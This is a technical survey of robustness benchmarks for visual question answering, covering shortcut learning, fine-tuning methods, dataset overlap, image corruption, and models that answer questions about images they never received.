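The final test has 1,733 head questions and 1,063 tail questions. Tail accuracy resembles worst-group accuracy, except that the groups consist of answers instead of people. The gap measure is

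Δ = (head accuracy − tail accuracy) / tail accuracy.

UpDn (bottom-up top-down) scores 49.1% on the head and 42.1% on the tail. Its gap is (49.1 − 42.1) / 42.1, or 16.6%.

| Model | Head (%) | Tail (%) | Gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only network | 34.8 | 24.0 | 45.0 |
| UpDn | 49.1 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| BAN | 51.9 | 47.2 | 9.9 |
| LXMERT | 57.7 | 49.8 | 15.9 |
| UpDn with RUBi | 40.8 | 35.7 | 14.3 |
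| UpDn with RUBi, question-only branch kept | 49.4 | 42.1 | 17.3 |
| UpDn with Learned-Mixin | 35.9 | 32.2 | 11.5 |

LXMERT, pretrained on about nine million image-text pairs, scores nearly eight points higher than UpDn on rare answers, but the gap between its accuracy on common and rare answers is almost the same as UpDn's.

The remedies from VQA-CP lowered accuracy on rare answers. RUBi normally discards its question-only branch after training, and this version reduced tail accuracy from 42.1% to 35.7%. Accuracy stayed at 42.1% only when Kervadec and colleagues kept the branch during the test, which defeats the purpose of the method. They tested Learned-Mixin without its entropy penalty because the penalty lowered accuracy further, but the method still lowered UpDn's tail accuracy by almost ten points. Its gap between common and rare answers is smaller than plain UpDn's only because its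 accuracy on common answers fell even more. A small gap is therefore a good result only if tail accuracy is also high.

Kervadec and colleagues checked that tail accuracy falls when a model trains on biased data. They trained UpDn on GQA's raw data and on a version with a more balanced distribution of answers. Overall accuracy on GQA was only slightly higher with the balanced version (60.7%, against 59.8% with the raw data), but tail accuracy rose from 41.9% to 45.4%, and accuracy on the very rarest answers rose from 18.3% to 24.6%.

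### VQA-CE: rules that join words and objects

GQA-OOD defines rarity by the question's context, so it does not directly target shortcuts like the one about rackets. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched for such shortcuts automatically and built VQA-CE (VQA-CounterExamples) from the cases where the shortcuts give the wrong answer.

They turned each training example in VQA v2 into a list of the words in its question, the objects that a detector found in its image, and its answer. A data-mining algorithm then found combinations that occur in at least about eight examples. Each combination that includes an answer becomes a rule, with the words and objects as its condition. For example:

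"what" + "sport" + racket in the image → "tennis".

This rule applies to 667 training examples and gives the right answer for 98% of them. Dancette and colleagues dropped rules that were right less than 30% of the time. When several rules had the same condition, they kept the most accurate one. They also dropped a longer rule if a shorter one gave the same answer more reliably. This left about 1.12 million rules, about 90% of which combine words with objects.

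They then applied the rules to the 214,354 validation questions of VQA v2. For 147,681 "easy" questions, at least one matching rule gives the right answer. For 63,298 counterexamples, every matching rule gives a wrong answer. One counterexample is "What sport field is in the background?", asked about a picture that contains a racket but has a soccer field behind it. They left the remaining 3,375 questions out of the benchmark because no rule applies to them.

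| Model | All (%) | Easy (%) | Counterexamples (%) | VQA-CP v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only network | 44.1 | 58.6 | 11.6 | 16.0 |
| UpDn | 63.5 | 76.7 | 33.9 | 39.7 |
| UpDn with RUBi | 61.9 | 75.0 | 32.3 | 44.2 |
| UpDn with Learned-Mixin +H | 61.2 | 73.1 | 34.3 | 52.1 |
| UpDn with Learned-Mixin +H and CSS | 53.6 | 62.1 | 34.4 | 59.0 |
| UpDn with random images | 63.3 | 76.2 | 34.4 | 55.4 |
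| ViLBERT | 67.8 | 80.5 | 39.2 | – |

The first three columns of scores come from one model trained on VQA v2, and the last comes from a copy trained on VQA-CP v2. Combining Learned-Mixin +H with CSS, which adds altered copies of training examples, raised UpDn's VQA-CP score by 19 points. The same combination gained half a point on the counterexamples and lost almost 15 points on the easy questions. The random-image method, which Teney and colleagues had used to show how easily VQA-CP scores can be inflated, also gained half a point on the counterexamples. ViLBERT, a model pretrained on images with captions, did better than any of the remedies.

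A low score on the counterexamples does not show which rule a model followed, if any. Dancette and colleagues therefore looked for rules whose answers always matched a model's. One of them answers "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the detector finds a skateboard. It applies to 31 validation questions and is wrong on four. UpDn and ViLBERT answered "skateboarding" all 31 times. The question-only network never did, and mostly answered "baseball", so the two larger models were using the image, but apparently not well enough to get the four exceptions right. Because the search covered over a million rules, some perfect matches on a handful of questions could arise by chance, so a match suggests that a model used a rule but does not prove it.

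### VQA-VS: nine shortcuts at once

A remedy might remove one shortcut but leave or even strengthen the others. To test this, Si, Meng and colleagues created VQA-VS (Varying Shortcuts), introduced in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022). They pooled VQA v2's public questions and randomly assigned 70% to training, 5% to validation and 25% to an ordinary test set. From that test set, they drew nine sets of unusual questions, each based on a different shortcut.

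Each shortcut starts from a feature of the question or image, such as a keyword. To find the keyword, Si and colleagues calculate how strongly each word w (outside the question's opening) is associated with the correct answer a:

MI(w, a) = log [ f(w, a) / (f(w) · f(a) / K) ],

where f counts the questions that contain the word, the answer or both, and K is the total number of questions. Suppose that, out of 100,000 questions, 500 mention "banana" and 2,000 have the answer "yellow". By chance, about 10 questions would have both. If 200 do, the ratio is 20 and its natural logarithm is about 3. The word with the highest value becomes the keyword, and the method chooses a key object from the image in the same way.

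Si and colleagues then group questions that share a keyword, a key object or a combination of features, and apply the GQA-OOD rule to find the rare answers in each group. The table uses a question about the colour of a vase of flowers as its example, and compares UpDn with and without Learned-Mixin +H.

| Basis of the shortcut | Example | UpDn (%) | With Learned-Mixin +H (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
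| Question opening | "what color" | 32.43 | 33.36 | +0.93 |
| Keyword | "vase" | 45.10 | 43.97 | −1.13 |
| Two keywords | "vase", "flowers" | 56.06 | 54.76 | −1.30 |
| Opening and keyword | "what color", "vase" | 55.29 | 53.23 | −2.06 |
| Key object | potted plant | 33.39 | 33.72 | +0.33 |
| Two key objects | potted plant, vase | 41.31 | 41.39 | +0.08 |
| Opening and object | "what color", potted plant | 46.45 | 46.15 | −0.30 |
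| Keyword and object | "vase", potted plant | 54.29 | 51.14 | −3.15 |
| Opening, keyword and object | all three | 56.92 | 54.97 | −1.95 |

Learned-Mixin +H uses the usual answers to each question opening, and its largest gain is on the set based on openings. That gain is less than a point, compared with more than ten on VQA-CP v2. The small gain on the set based on key objects may not be a separate effect, because 49% of its questions are also in the set based on openings. On the ordinary test, the method lowers accuracy from 65.2% to 56.9%.

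Si and colleagues also tried two other priors. Replacing the frequencies for each opening with the predictions of a question-only network raised scores on all five sets that involve keywords, by 0.1 to 0.8 points, but lowered them on the other four by 1.0 to 1.4 points. Using an image-only network instead lowered scores on all nine. Each version of the method helps, at best, with the regularity its designer chose as the prior.

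LPF also plays down predictable training examples, with a setting that controls how strongly it does so. Raising the setting from 1 to 5 increased the VQA-CP v2 score from 52.1% to 55.7%, but reduced the average over the nine sets from 45.0% to 43.3%. Both averages were below plain UpDn's 46.8%.

LXMERT beat UpDn on every set, by 4.0 to 10.5 points. But it also did better on the ordinary test, so its accuracy fell by an average of 18.5 points from ordinary to unusual questions, almost the same as UpDn's 18.4. Pretraining made the model more accurate but, by this measure, no more robust. Some of LXMERT's advantage may also come from familiar images, since its pretraining data and VQA-VS draw partly on the same image collection.

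The benchmarks differ on how to choose between versions of a model. GQA-OOD includes a validation set with rare answers so that researchers don't tune on the test set. Si and colleagues use ordinary validation questions because, they argue, developers usually don't know in advance how the data will shift. The choice can change which method scores higher. SSL, a method that trains on mismatched images and questions, beat UpDn by 0.3 points when versions were chosen using unusual validation questions, but trailed it by 1.2 points when they were chosen using ordinary ones.

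### Rare answers, hard answers and sound inferences

A model may fail on rare answers because it relies on common ones, but questions with rare answers may also be harder. Kervadec and colleagues trained a model that receives the annotators' list of objects and their properties instead of the output of an object detector. Its accuracy hardly changed as the answers became rarer, while ordinary models' accuracy on the rarest answers was about 30 points below their overall score. This suggests that questions with rare answers are not much harder to work out once the contents of the image are known.

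The objects that rare answers name may still be harder to detect. For the test question "Which kind of clothing is white?", the right answer is "glove", but UpDn and LXMERT both answered "coat". A glove is usually smaller than a coat, and a detector may have been trained on fewer examples of gloves. Tail accuracy doesn't show whether a model failed to recognise the glove and guessed, or could have recognised it but followed the prior anyway.

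Si and colleagues varied the share of common-answer examples in the training data while keeping the size of the training set fixed. As the share rose, UpDn's accuracy on rare answers dropped substantially for every shortcut, while its accuracy on common answers levelled off once they made up only 30% of the data. The difficulty of rare answers therefore depends at least partly on how often they appear in training. The experiment doesn't show why, because adding rare examples both weakens the model's prior towards common answers and gives it more training on rare ones.

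VQA-CE is ambiguous in a different way, because many of its rules are also good reasoning. A person asked what sport someone is playing would also look for a racket. Evidence of a shortcut therefore has to come from the counterexamples, the questions where the rules give the wrong answer. Some of these are not real counterexamples. In one, the object detector had mistaken a scooter for a skateboard. Dancette and colleagues inspected a sample and judged that only a minority were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. When they repeated the analysis with human labels for the objects, UpDn scored 37.8% on the counterexamples, still 26 points below its overall accuracy.

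The mix of questions explains part of that difference. Most yes/no questions are easy by the VQA-CE definition, while most questions that begin with "what", "where" or "why", which have many more possible answers, are counterexamples. Comparing two models on the same counterexamples is therefore safer than treating one model's drop as a measure of its shortcut learning.

VQA-VS covers more shortcuts, but its sets overlap and its image annotations distinguish only 81 kinds of object. Its keywords also depend on the correct answer, so two questions with the same wording can be put in different groups. Improvement on all nine sets would be better evidence of grounding than improvement on one, although a model could still be using a shortcut that none of the sets test.

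### A recent VLM on the older tests

Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025), in *FRAMES-VQA*, tested PaliGemma-3B, a small VLM from Google, on two of these benchmarks. Before any training on VQA v2, it scored 54.4% on the full validation set and 30.7% on the VQA-CE counterexamples. After fine-tuning on VQA v2, it scored 86.3% and 71.7%. The remaining gap of about 15 points is half the size of UpDn's, and PaliGemma answered more than twice as many counterexamples correctly. The fine-tuned scores are somewhat inflated, because Huang and colleagues chose which version of the model to keep using the full validation set, which contains the counterexamples.

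On GQA-OOD, the same model scored 54.0% after fine-tuning on a tenth of GQA's training data, compared with 67.0% on GQA itself. The GQA-OOD result has no separate scores for head and tail, so the gap between common and rare answers is unknown.

The scores before fine-tuning are harder to interpret. Dancette and colleagues mined their rules from the VQA v2 training set, and a VLM trained mostly on other data may have learned different rules. An answer that is rare in GQA may also be common in the VLM's own training data. For such a model, a wrong answer on these tests shows that the question was difficult, but not that the model used the shortcut the test was designed to detect.

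## FRAMES-VQA: one model fine-tuned once and tested on ten datasets

The benchmarks described so far draw their training and test questions from a single collection. A system in use faces a broader change, because its users may take different kinds of photographs and ask different kinds of questions. Researchers can approximate this by training a model on one VQA dataset and testing it on others. FRAMES-VQA, from Huang and colleagues, fine-tunes a VLM on one dataset and tests it on that dataset and nine others, although one of the nine probably shares many questions with the model's training data.

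### Training on one dataset and testing on another

In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) asked whether models learn to answer questions about images or only learn the dataset they are trained on. They studied ViLBERT and ALBEF, both pretrained on images with captions. They fine-tuned (further trained) each model on one of four datasets and then tested it on all four. Besides VQA v2 and GQA, they used Visual Genome, which has no yes/no questions, and VizWiz, whose questions come from blind people who photographed something and asked about it aloud.

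The table gives the results for a version of ALBEF that writes its answers freely instead of choosing from a list.

| Fine-tuned on | VQA v2 (%) | GQA (%) | Visual Genome (%) | VizWiz (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 72.1 | 50.1 | 39.2 | 19.8 |
| GQA | 50.3 | 64.2 | 22.8 | 12.5 |
| Visual Genome | 33.4 | 23.6 | 44.6 | 12.3 |
| VizWiz | 34.4 | 22.8 | 9.1 | 47.1 |

On every test, the model fine-tuned on the same dataset does best. Fine-tuning on VQA v2 transfers best to the other three datasets, but ALBEF trained this way still scores 5 points lower on Visual Genome, 14 on GQA and 27 on VizWiz than ALBEF fine-tuned on those datasets. The VizWiz training set has only about 20,500 questions, less than a twentieth as many as VQA v2, so the match between training and test data mattered more than the number of questions.

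Some of the loss could come from unfamiliar answers. About 28% of VizWiz questions are unanswerable because the photograph is blurred or dark, or misses the object, and a model is unlikely to learn to give that answer from VQA v2. A classifier limited to the most frequent VQA v2 answers could score at most 43.6% on VizWiz. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked separately at VizWiz questions whose answers are frequent in both datasets. On these, ALBEF scored 52.9% after fine-tuning on VizWiz and 29.0% after fine-tuning on VQA v2. Limiting the comparison to these questions narrowed the gap only from 27 points to 24.

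The scoring rule also marks some correct answers wrong. For one photograph in Visual Genome, the question is "When was this photo taken?" and the only accepted answer is "daytime". A model fine-tuned on VQA v2 answered "winter", which was also correct. When people graded ViLBERT's answers, its accuracy rose by as much as 33.5 points. The increase was usually larger on unfamiliar datasets, where the model had not learned whether to answer "table" or "on table". Human grading narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets but did not close it.

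Many of the remaining errors were real failures. ViLBERT fine-tuned on GQA scored 47 points lower on Visual Genome questions with the answer "dog" than on GQA questions with the same answer, and 43 points lower for "cat". GQA mostly asks "What animal ...?", while Visual Genome asks questions like "Who is holding the Frisbee?" The model had apparently learned to name animals mainly when the question mentioned animals.

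### PaliGemma on ten datasets

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B on the 443,752 training questions of VQA v2 using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. They then tested the model on nine other datasets without further training. They also tried several methods that limit how much fine-tuning changes a model, and the table includes three of them.

| Test set and what changes | Before fine-tuning (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | WiSE-FT (%) | FTP (%) | SPD (%) |
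|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 validation: nothing | 54.4 | 86.3 | 71.4 | 81.8 | 87.4 |
| IV-VQA: an irrelevant object removed | 64.0 | 94.4 | 85.1 | 92.6 | 95.3 |
| CV-VQA: one counted object removed | 44.7 | 69.4 | 64.6 | 67.9 | 68.9 |
| VQA-Rephrasings: question reworded | 50.1 | 78.9 | 66.4 | 76.7 | 79.5 |
| VQA-CP: usual answers | 54.3 | 86.2 | 70.9 | 81.4 | 87.3 |
| VQA-CE: counterexamples to simple rules | 30.7 | 71.7 | 48.7 | 64.1 | 73.5 |
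| AdVQA: questions written to fool a model | 30.5 | 49.8 | 44.0 | 51.0 | 50.9 |
| TextVQA: text to read in the image | 14.9 | 42.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 | 43.6 |
| VizWiz: users' own photographs and questions | 16.8 | 22.9 | 22.4 | 25.7 | 23.1 |
| OK-VQA: outside knowledge needed | 28.6 | 48.3 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 50.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved accuracy on all ten sets, whereas in image classification it often lowers accuracy on shifted images. Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning did less harm to PaliGemma because it used the same kind of training objective as pretraining. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025) note in *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* that PaliGemma's pretraining also included VQA tasks.

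Part of the improvement probably comes just from learning the expected form of answer. Huang and colleagues also tested LLaVA-7B, which scored 3.3% on VQA v2 before fine-tuning and 72.5% after training on a tenth of the data. A model that always gave the most common answer would score about 25%, so LLaVA-7B's initial score must have been so low mostly because exact matching rejected the form of its replies.

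The lowest scores are on the datasets with new questions. PaliGemma's 22.9% on VizWiz is only about three points above ALBEF's 19.8%, although the two studies used different numbers of VizWiz questions.

### AdVQA: people trying to fool a model

Sheng, Singh and colleagues built AdVQA (Adversarial VQA) by asking crowd workers to find questions that the model that won the 2020 VQA Challenge could not answer (*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, 2021). A worker saw a photograph, typed a question and received the model's answer, and repeated this until the model made a mistake. Workers could stop after ten failed attempts. Two other people then checked that the answer was wrong and that the question could be answered from the image, and only from the image, and a third person settled disagreements. Ten people then answered each question that passed.

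The workers asked 75,669 questions, of which 28,522 fooled the model and passed the check. On average, a successful question took about five tries and four minutes. Many of the questions involve counting or reading small text. People scored 91.2% on the test portion. Excluding the model used to collect the data, models that received both the image and the question scored between 25% and 34%. A language model that received only the question scored 26.9%, about the same as most of those models.

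The questions are partly tailored to that one model. It scored 10.3%, but a copy trained from a different random starting point scored 26.6%. Some of PaliGemma's advantage over the models of 2021 may therefore come from having different weaknesses. PaliGemma's 49.8% is still far below human accuracy. FRAMES-VQA lists 10,000 questions in the set, while Sheng and colleagues report 5,123 for validation and 23,399 for testing.

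### Restraining the changes to the weights

Fine-tuning can overwrite useful things that a model learned in pretraining. The three methods in the table try to prevent this in different ways:

- **WiSE-FT** averages the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, here in equal parts.
- **FTP** (Fast Trainable Projection) sets a limit on how far each layer may move from its pretrained weights, learns that limit during training, and scales back any larger change.
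- **SPD** (Selective Projection Decay) pulls back only those layers in which the latest training step points against the change made so far.

WiSE-FT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on every test set. It works best when the pretrained model already does well on the shifted test sets, which PaliGemma did not. Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights therefore lost much of what the model had learned in fine-tuning.

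*Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Tian, Huang and Kira, 2024) introduced SPD, which had the best average over the nine shifted sets, at 63.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 62.6% and FTP 62.2%. These differences are small, and Huang and colleagues give single scores with no measure of variation between runs. Members of the same research group also developed SPD and FTP.

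FTP lost 4.5 points on VQA v2 but gained 7.0 on TextVQA and almost 3 each on VizWiz and OK-VQA. This would be a good trade for a developer who expects very different users. On LLaVA-7B, however, FTP averaged 26.2% on the latter three datasets, while ordinary fine-tuning averaged 28.7%.

### Measuring the distance between datasets

Huang and colleagues also wanted to know whether accuracy falls as the data become less familiar. They ran each example through PaliGemma and averaged the features in its last layer, which gave a list of numbers z. They then calculated its Mahalanobis distance from the VQA v2 training data,

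S(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)],

where μ is the average of the training features and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The formula counts a difference as large if it is large compared with the usual variation in the training data.

Suppose there are two independent features with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An example that differs from the average by 5 on only the first feature has a distance of 0.5, but one that differs by 5 on only the second has a distance of 5, because such a value is much rarer in training. A dataset's score is the average distance of its examples.

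With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy tended to fall as distance from the training data grew. The correlation was −0.74 for images, −0.63 for questions and −0.78 for both together. Among the examples farthest from the training data when image and question were taken together, 46% had an unusual question about an ordinary image, 10% had an ordinary question about an unusual image, and 15% were unusual in both respects. Typical questions far from the training data were about the name of the knot in a tie or the species of a fish on a plate.

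These correlations rest on about ten datasets, and a dataset's difficulty depends on more than its distance from the training data. CV-VQA has the smallest distance, but PaliGemma gets almost a third of its questions wrong, probably because they all involve counting. TextVQA and OK-VQA are far from the training data, but they also require reading or outside knowledge, which would make them hard at any distance. A developer can use the measure to spot new data that look unfamiliar, but not to predict how many answers will be wrong.

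### Questions the model had already seen

PaliGemma's 86.2% on VQA-CP is weak evidence of robustness to a change in the usual answers, because Agrawal and colleagues drew the test set from the pooled training and validation questions of VQA v2. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on the training questions and used the validation questions to choose which version to keep, so they had already used every test question in one of these two ways. About 67% of the pooled questions are training questions. If the test set has a similar share, PaliGemma had already trained on roughly 148,000 of the 220,000 test questions.

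The scores fit this explanation. In every column of the table, the scores on VQA-CP and the VQA v2 validation set are within half a point of each other, even before fine-tuning. The VQA-CP test questions are unusually hard only for a model trained on VQA-CP's training portion. ALBEF, fine-tuned that way, scored 49.6% on VQA-CP, compared with 72.1% on VQA v2. Si and colleagues had already pointed out the reverse problem, that VQA-CP's training portion contains VQA v2 validation questions, so researchers have to train a separate model for each dataset.

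If anything, overlap should have pushed the VQA-CP score above the validation score. PaliGemma may have memorised little, or the validation score may also be too high. The second possibility is supported by the model's 95.8% score on Huang and colleagues' VQA v2 validation sample after they trained all its weights on a tenth of the data. Sheng and colleagues measured human accuracy at 84.7% on part of the same validation set. A model can beat a single person by learning which answer most annotators prefer, but to score 95.8% it would have to pick that answer almost every time. The same model averaged only 60.7% on the six sets from IV-VQA to AdVQA, several of which reuse VQA v2 questions.

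The image-edited sets have a milder form of the problem. *Towards Causal VQA* (Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz, 2019) used an image-generating network to remove objects from photographs. FRAMES-VQA has 119,907 questions for IV-VQA and 4,141 for CV-VQA, which exactly match the numbers of edits that paper made to VQA v2 validation images. PaliGemma was not fine-tuned on those questions, but the unedited versions were used to help select the model. Choosing among a few versions of the model should inflate the scores only slightly.

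The bigger problem with these two sets is that their scores have no proper baseline. IV-VQA includes only questions on which all ten annotators agreed, which makes it easier than VQA v2 and helps explain the 94.4%. CV-VQA contains only counting questions. Measuring the effect of an edit requires comparing a model's answers to the same question before and after it, as Agarwal and colleagues did with three older models. Removing an irrelevant object changed between 6.5% and 17.9% of the answers, although none should have changed. When they removed one of the objects to be counted, 78% to 81% of the answers failed to drop by one. FRAMES-VQA does not report such figures for PaliGemma.

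The overlap also affects the comparison of fine-tuning methods. AdVQA, TextVQA, VizWiz and OK-VQA have questions written separately from VQA v2. Over these four, FTP averages 44.2%, SPD 41.9% and ordinary fine-tuning 40.8%. FTP scores highest here, but it has the lowest full average of the three.

### Blur, noise and other image damage

None of the nine sets varies only image quality. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) does this with 49 kinds of alteration, most at three strengths, for a total of 133 settings. It tests 11 open models on samples from two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMBench and MMMU-Pro, and also tests each model without the image.

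How bad an altered image looked to a person poorly predicted how much accuracy fell. Across nine models, a strong reduction in brightness lowered MMBench accuracy by an average of 1.6 points, while mild glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels, lowered it by 8.1. The worst setting for each model lowered accuracy by between 26 and 34 points. The most harmful alterations included upsampling, which resizes the image and fills in new pixels, and elastic distortion, which bends it. Strong upsampling removed about 66% of the benefit of having an image.

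Saxena and colleagues suggest that such distortions disrupt the small patches into which most image encoders divide a picture, while changes in brightness leave the arrangement within each patch intact. They did not test this explanation directly. Some of their results need careful interpretation. Turning the image upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points, but turning it can also change the right answer to a question about what is above or below something else. Mild glass blur lowered the score more than strong glass blur, which may mean the strength settings were in the wrong order for this effect.

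On MMMU-Pro, the image added 11.9 points on average, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. A small drop in score when images are damaged can therefore mean that a model barely used the image. On MMMU-Pro, the image added 7.1 points for Qwen3-VL-4B, which scored slightly higher on average with damaged images than with clean ones.

*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) found a larger average loss. Image damage lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on six general benchmarks from 74.9% to 63.9%, while the figures from Saxena and colleagues imply an average loss of only about 2.5 points for the same model on MMBench. The average loss depends heavily on the choice of questions and image damage. The six benchmarks include questions about charts, infographics and written text, where small details matter more, and the two studies used different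 mixtures of damage.

The studies agree more on what does not make a model robust. In VLM-RobustBench, larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* compared ordinary models with versions trained to reason at length before answering, and found that damage affected both similarly. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B started higher, at 79.9%, but fell to 66.1%. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier test with 14 kinds of damage and seven benchmarks, in which accuracy on clean images was only weakly related to robustness.

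Reasoning made models more vulnerable to a different change, the addition of true but irrelevant content. Sun and colleagues added such content to 506 images, leaving the original evidence visible and the right answer unchanged. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 1.2 points, while its reasoning version lost 4.0. All five reasoning models built on the older Qwen2.5-VL also lost more than the model they came from. In many of the wrong answers, the model cited the added content as evidence.

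## Mirage: models that answer without the image

A VLM sometimes receives a question about an image without the image itself, perhaps because an upload failed. It should reply that the image is missing, but many models answer as if they had received it. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) calls such an answer a mirage if it describes the missing image and expresses no doubt. A mirage differs from a hallucinated object, which a model adds to an image it did receive.

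A March 2026 study by Asadi and colleagues found that leading models often produce mirages and keep most of their benchmark accuracy without images. Earlier researchers had trained separate question-only networks to measure how well the questions could be answered from text alone. Asadi and colleagues instead tested the same VLM with and without the image. Some of the accuracy without images came from lucky guesses, because most of the questions were multiple-choice.

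### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Phantom-0, the study's test for mirages, has 200 questions about images that the models never receive. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, birds, licence plates and floor plans. Asadi and colleagues sent each question without further instructions, and GPT-5 judged whether the reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. All other replies counted as mirages.

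The models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages over 60% of the time on average. Without an image, Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate reading "BYR 3342" and a crowd of 98 people. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide that wasn't provided, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The mirage rate depends on the prompt's wording. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. In ordinary chat products, the models detected missing images more often.

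The automatic judge may also have counted too many mirages. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar judge with human labels, and people agreed with only 48% of its mirage verdicts. However, that test included wrong images as well as blank ones, and the judge counted accurate descriptions of a wrong image as mirages. That cannot happen in Phantom-0, so any overcount there is probably smaller.

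Asadi and colleagues also looked at which diseases a model invents. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, 200 times each, without attaching any images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases together were more common, including heart attacks and melanoma, which need urgent treatment.

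The prompt probably encouraged this. It stated that one image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which a healthy person is less likely to need. The experiment also tested only one model. Even so, a failed upload could lead a model to give an alarming diagnosis without seeing an image.

### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues define the mirage score as

accuracy without the image / accuracy with the image × 100%.

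A model that scores 80% with images and 60% without them has a mirage score of 75% (60/80). The study tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks. Three were medical or biological: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions). The others were MMMU-Pro (college-level questions) and two video benchmarks. The models' average mirage scores were between 70% and 80%, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

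Many of these questions are easier to answer from text than they look. *MMGist* (2026) attributes this to wording that makes only one answer plausible and to questions that test knowledge instead of sight. In its tests, models without images scored 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluations* found that the answer options alone can be enough on several benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro. In an example from *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026), a model can guess that a sidewalk is grey because most sidewalks are.

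Models may also have memorized test questions from their training data. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The prompts in the main experiment also named the benchmark.

GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks in this comparison when the prompt acknowledged that the image was missing and told it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower with this instruction in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that models reason differently when they behave as though an image were present. But the instruction also required a reason, and "take your best guess" may lead a model to put in less effort. With one model and one wording, we can't tell these explanations apart. Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by asking a model to guess,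 and this result suggests they may miss some.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

Lucky guesses raise the mirage score. On four-option questions, a model that guesses at random without the image scores 25% on average. If it scores 50% with images, its mirage score is 50% even if the text contains no clues. The effect is larger on VQA-RAD, where Asadi and colleagues used only yes/no questions. A model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of that accuracy by guessing at random without them. This may help explain why medical benchmarks had the highest mirage scores.

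Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, object to such ratios for the same reason. They subtract the chance score c from both accuracies:

corrected retention = (accuracy without image − c) / (accuracy with image − c).

For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open VLM, the uncorrected ratios on the benchmark BLINK and on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse were almost the same, at 0.83 and 0.85. Correction lowered them to 0.27 and 0.66. On MMStar, it lowered the ratio from 0.47 to about zero.

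Asadi and colleagues published enough figures to correct nine of their results. In the table, c is 20% for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which have five options, and 25% for MMMU-Pro, which has four.

| Benchmark | Model | With image (%) | Without image (%) | Mirage score (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71 | 57 |
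| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 35 |

The correction lowers the average from 63% to 47%. All nine image-free scores are still far above chance, so the finding that models can answer many of these questions from text still holds. The weakest score, Gemini 3 Pro's on MicroVQA, reflects 335 correct answers, compared with about 208 expected from guessing.

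Asadi and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that accuracy without images was greater in every case than the accuracy that images added. After correction, this is true of five of the nine results. Even before correction, it is false for Gemini 3 Pro on two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, for example, the model scored 32.1% without images, and the images added 36.7 points. These figures may come from a different run than the published mirage scores. The correction is also too strong if a model sometimes declined to answer instead of guessing.

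Questions without answer options avoid most of this problem, because the chance of guessing the answer is close to zero. Ye and colleagues removed the images from such questions in a public training collection. Gemma-3 kept 73% of its accuracy and InternVL3-9B kept 48%.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 chest X-ray questions from ReXVQA, with the images removed. On held-out questions, the model beat every frontier VLM in the comparison and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Random guessing would score 25%, so chance cannot explain this result.

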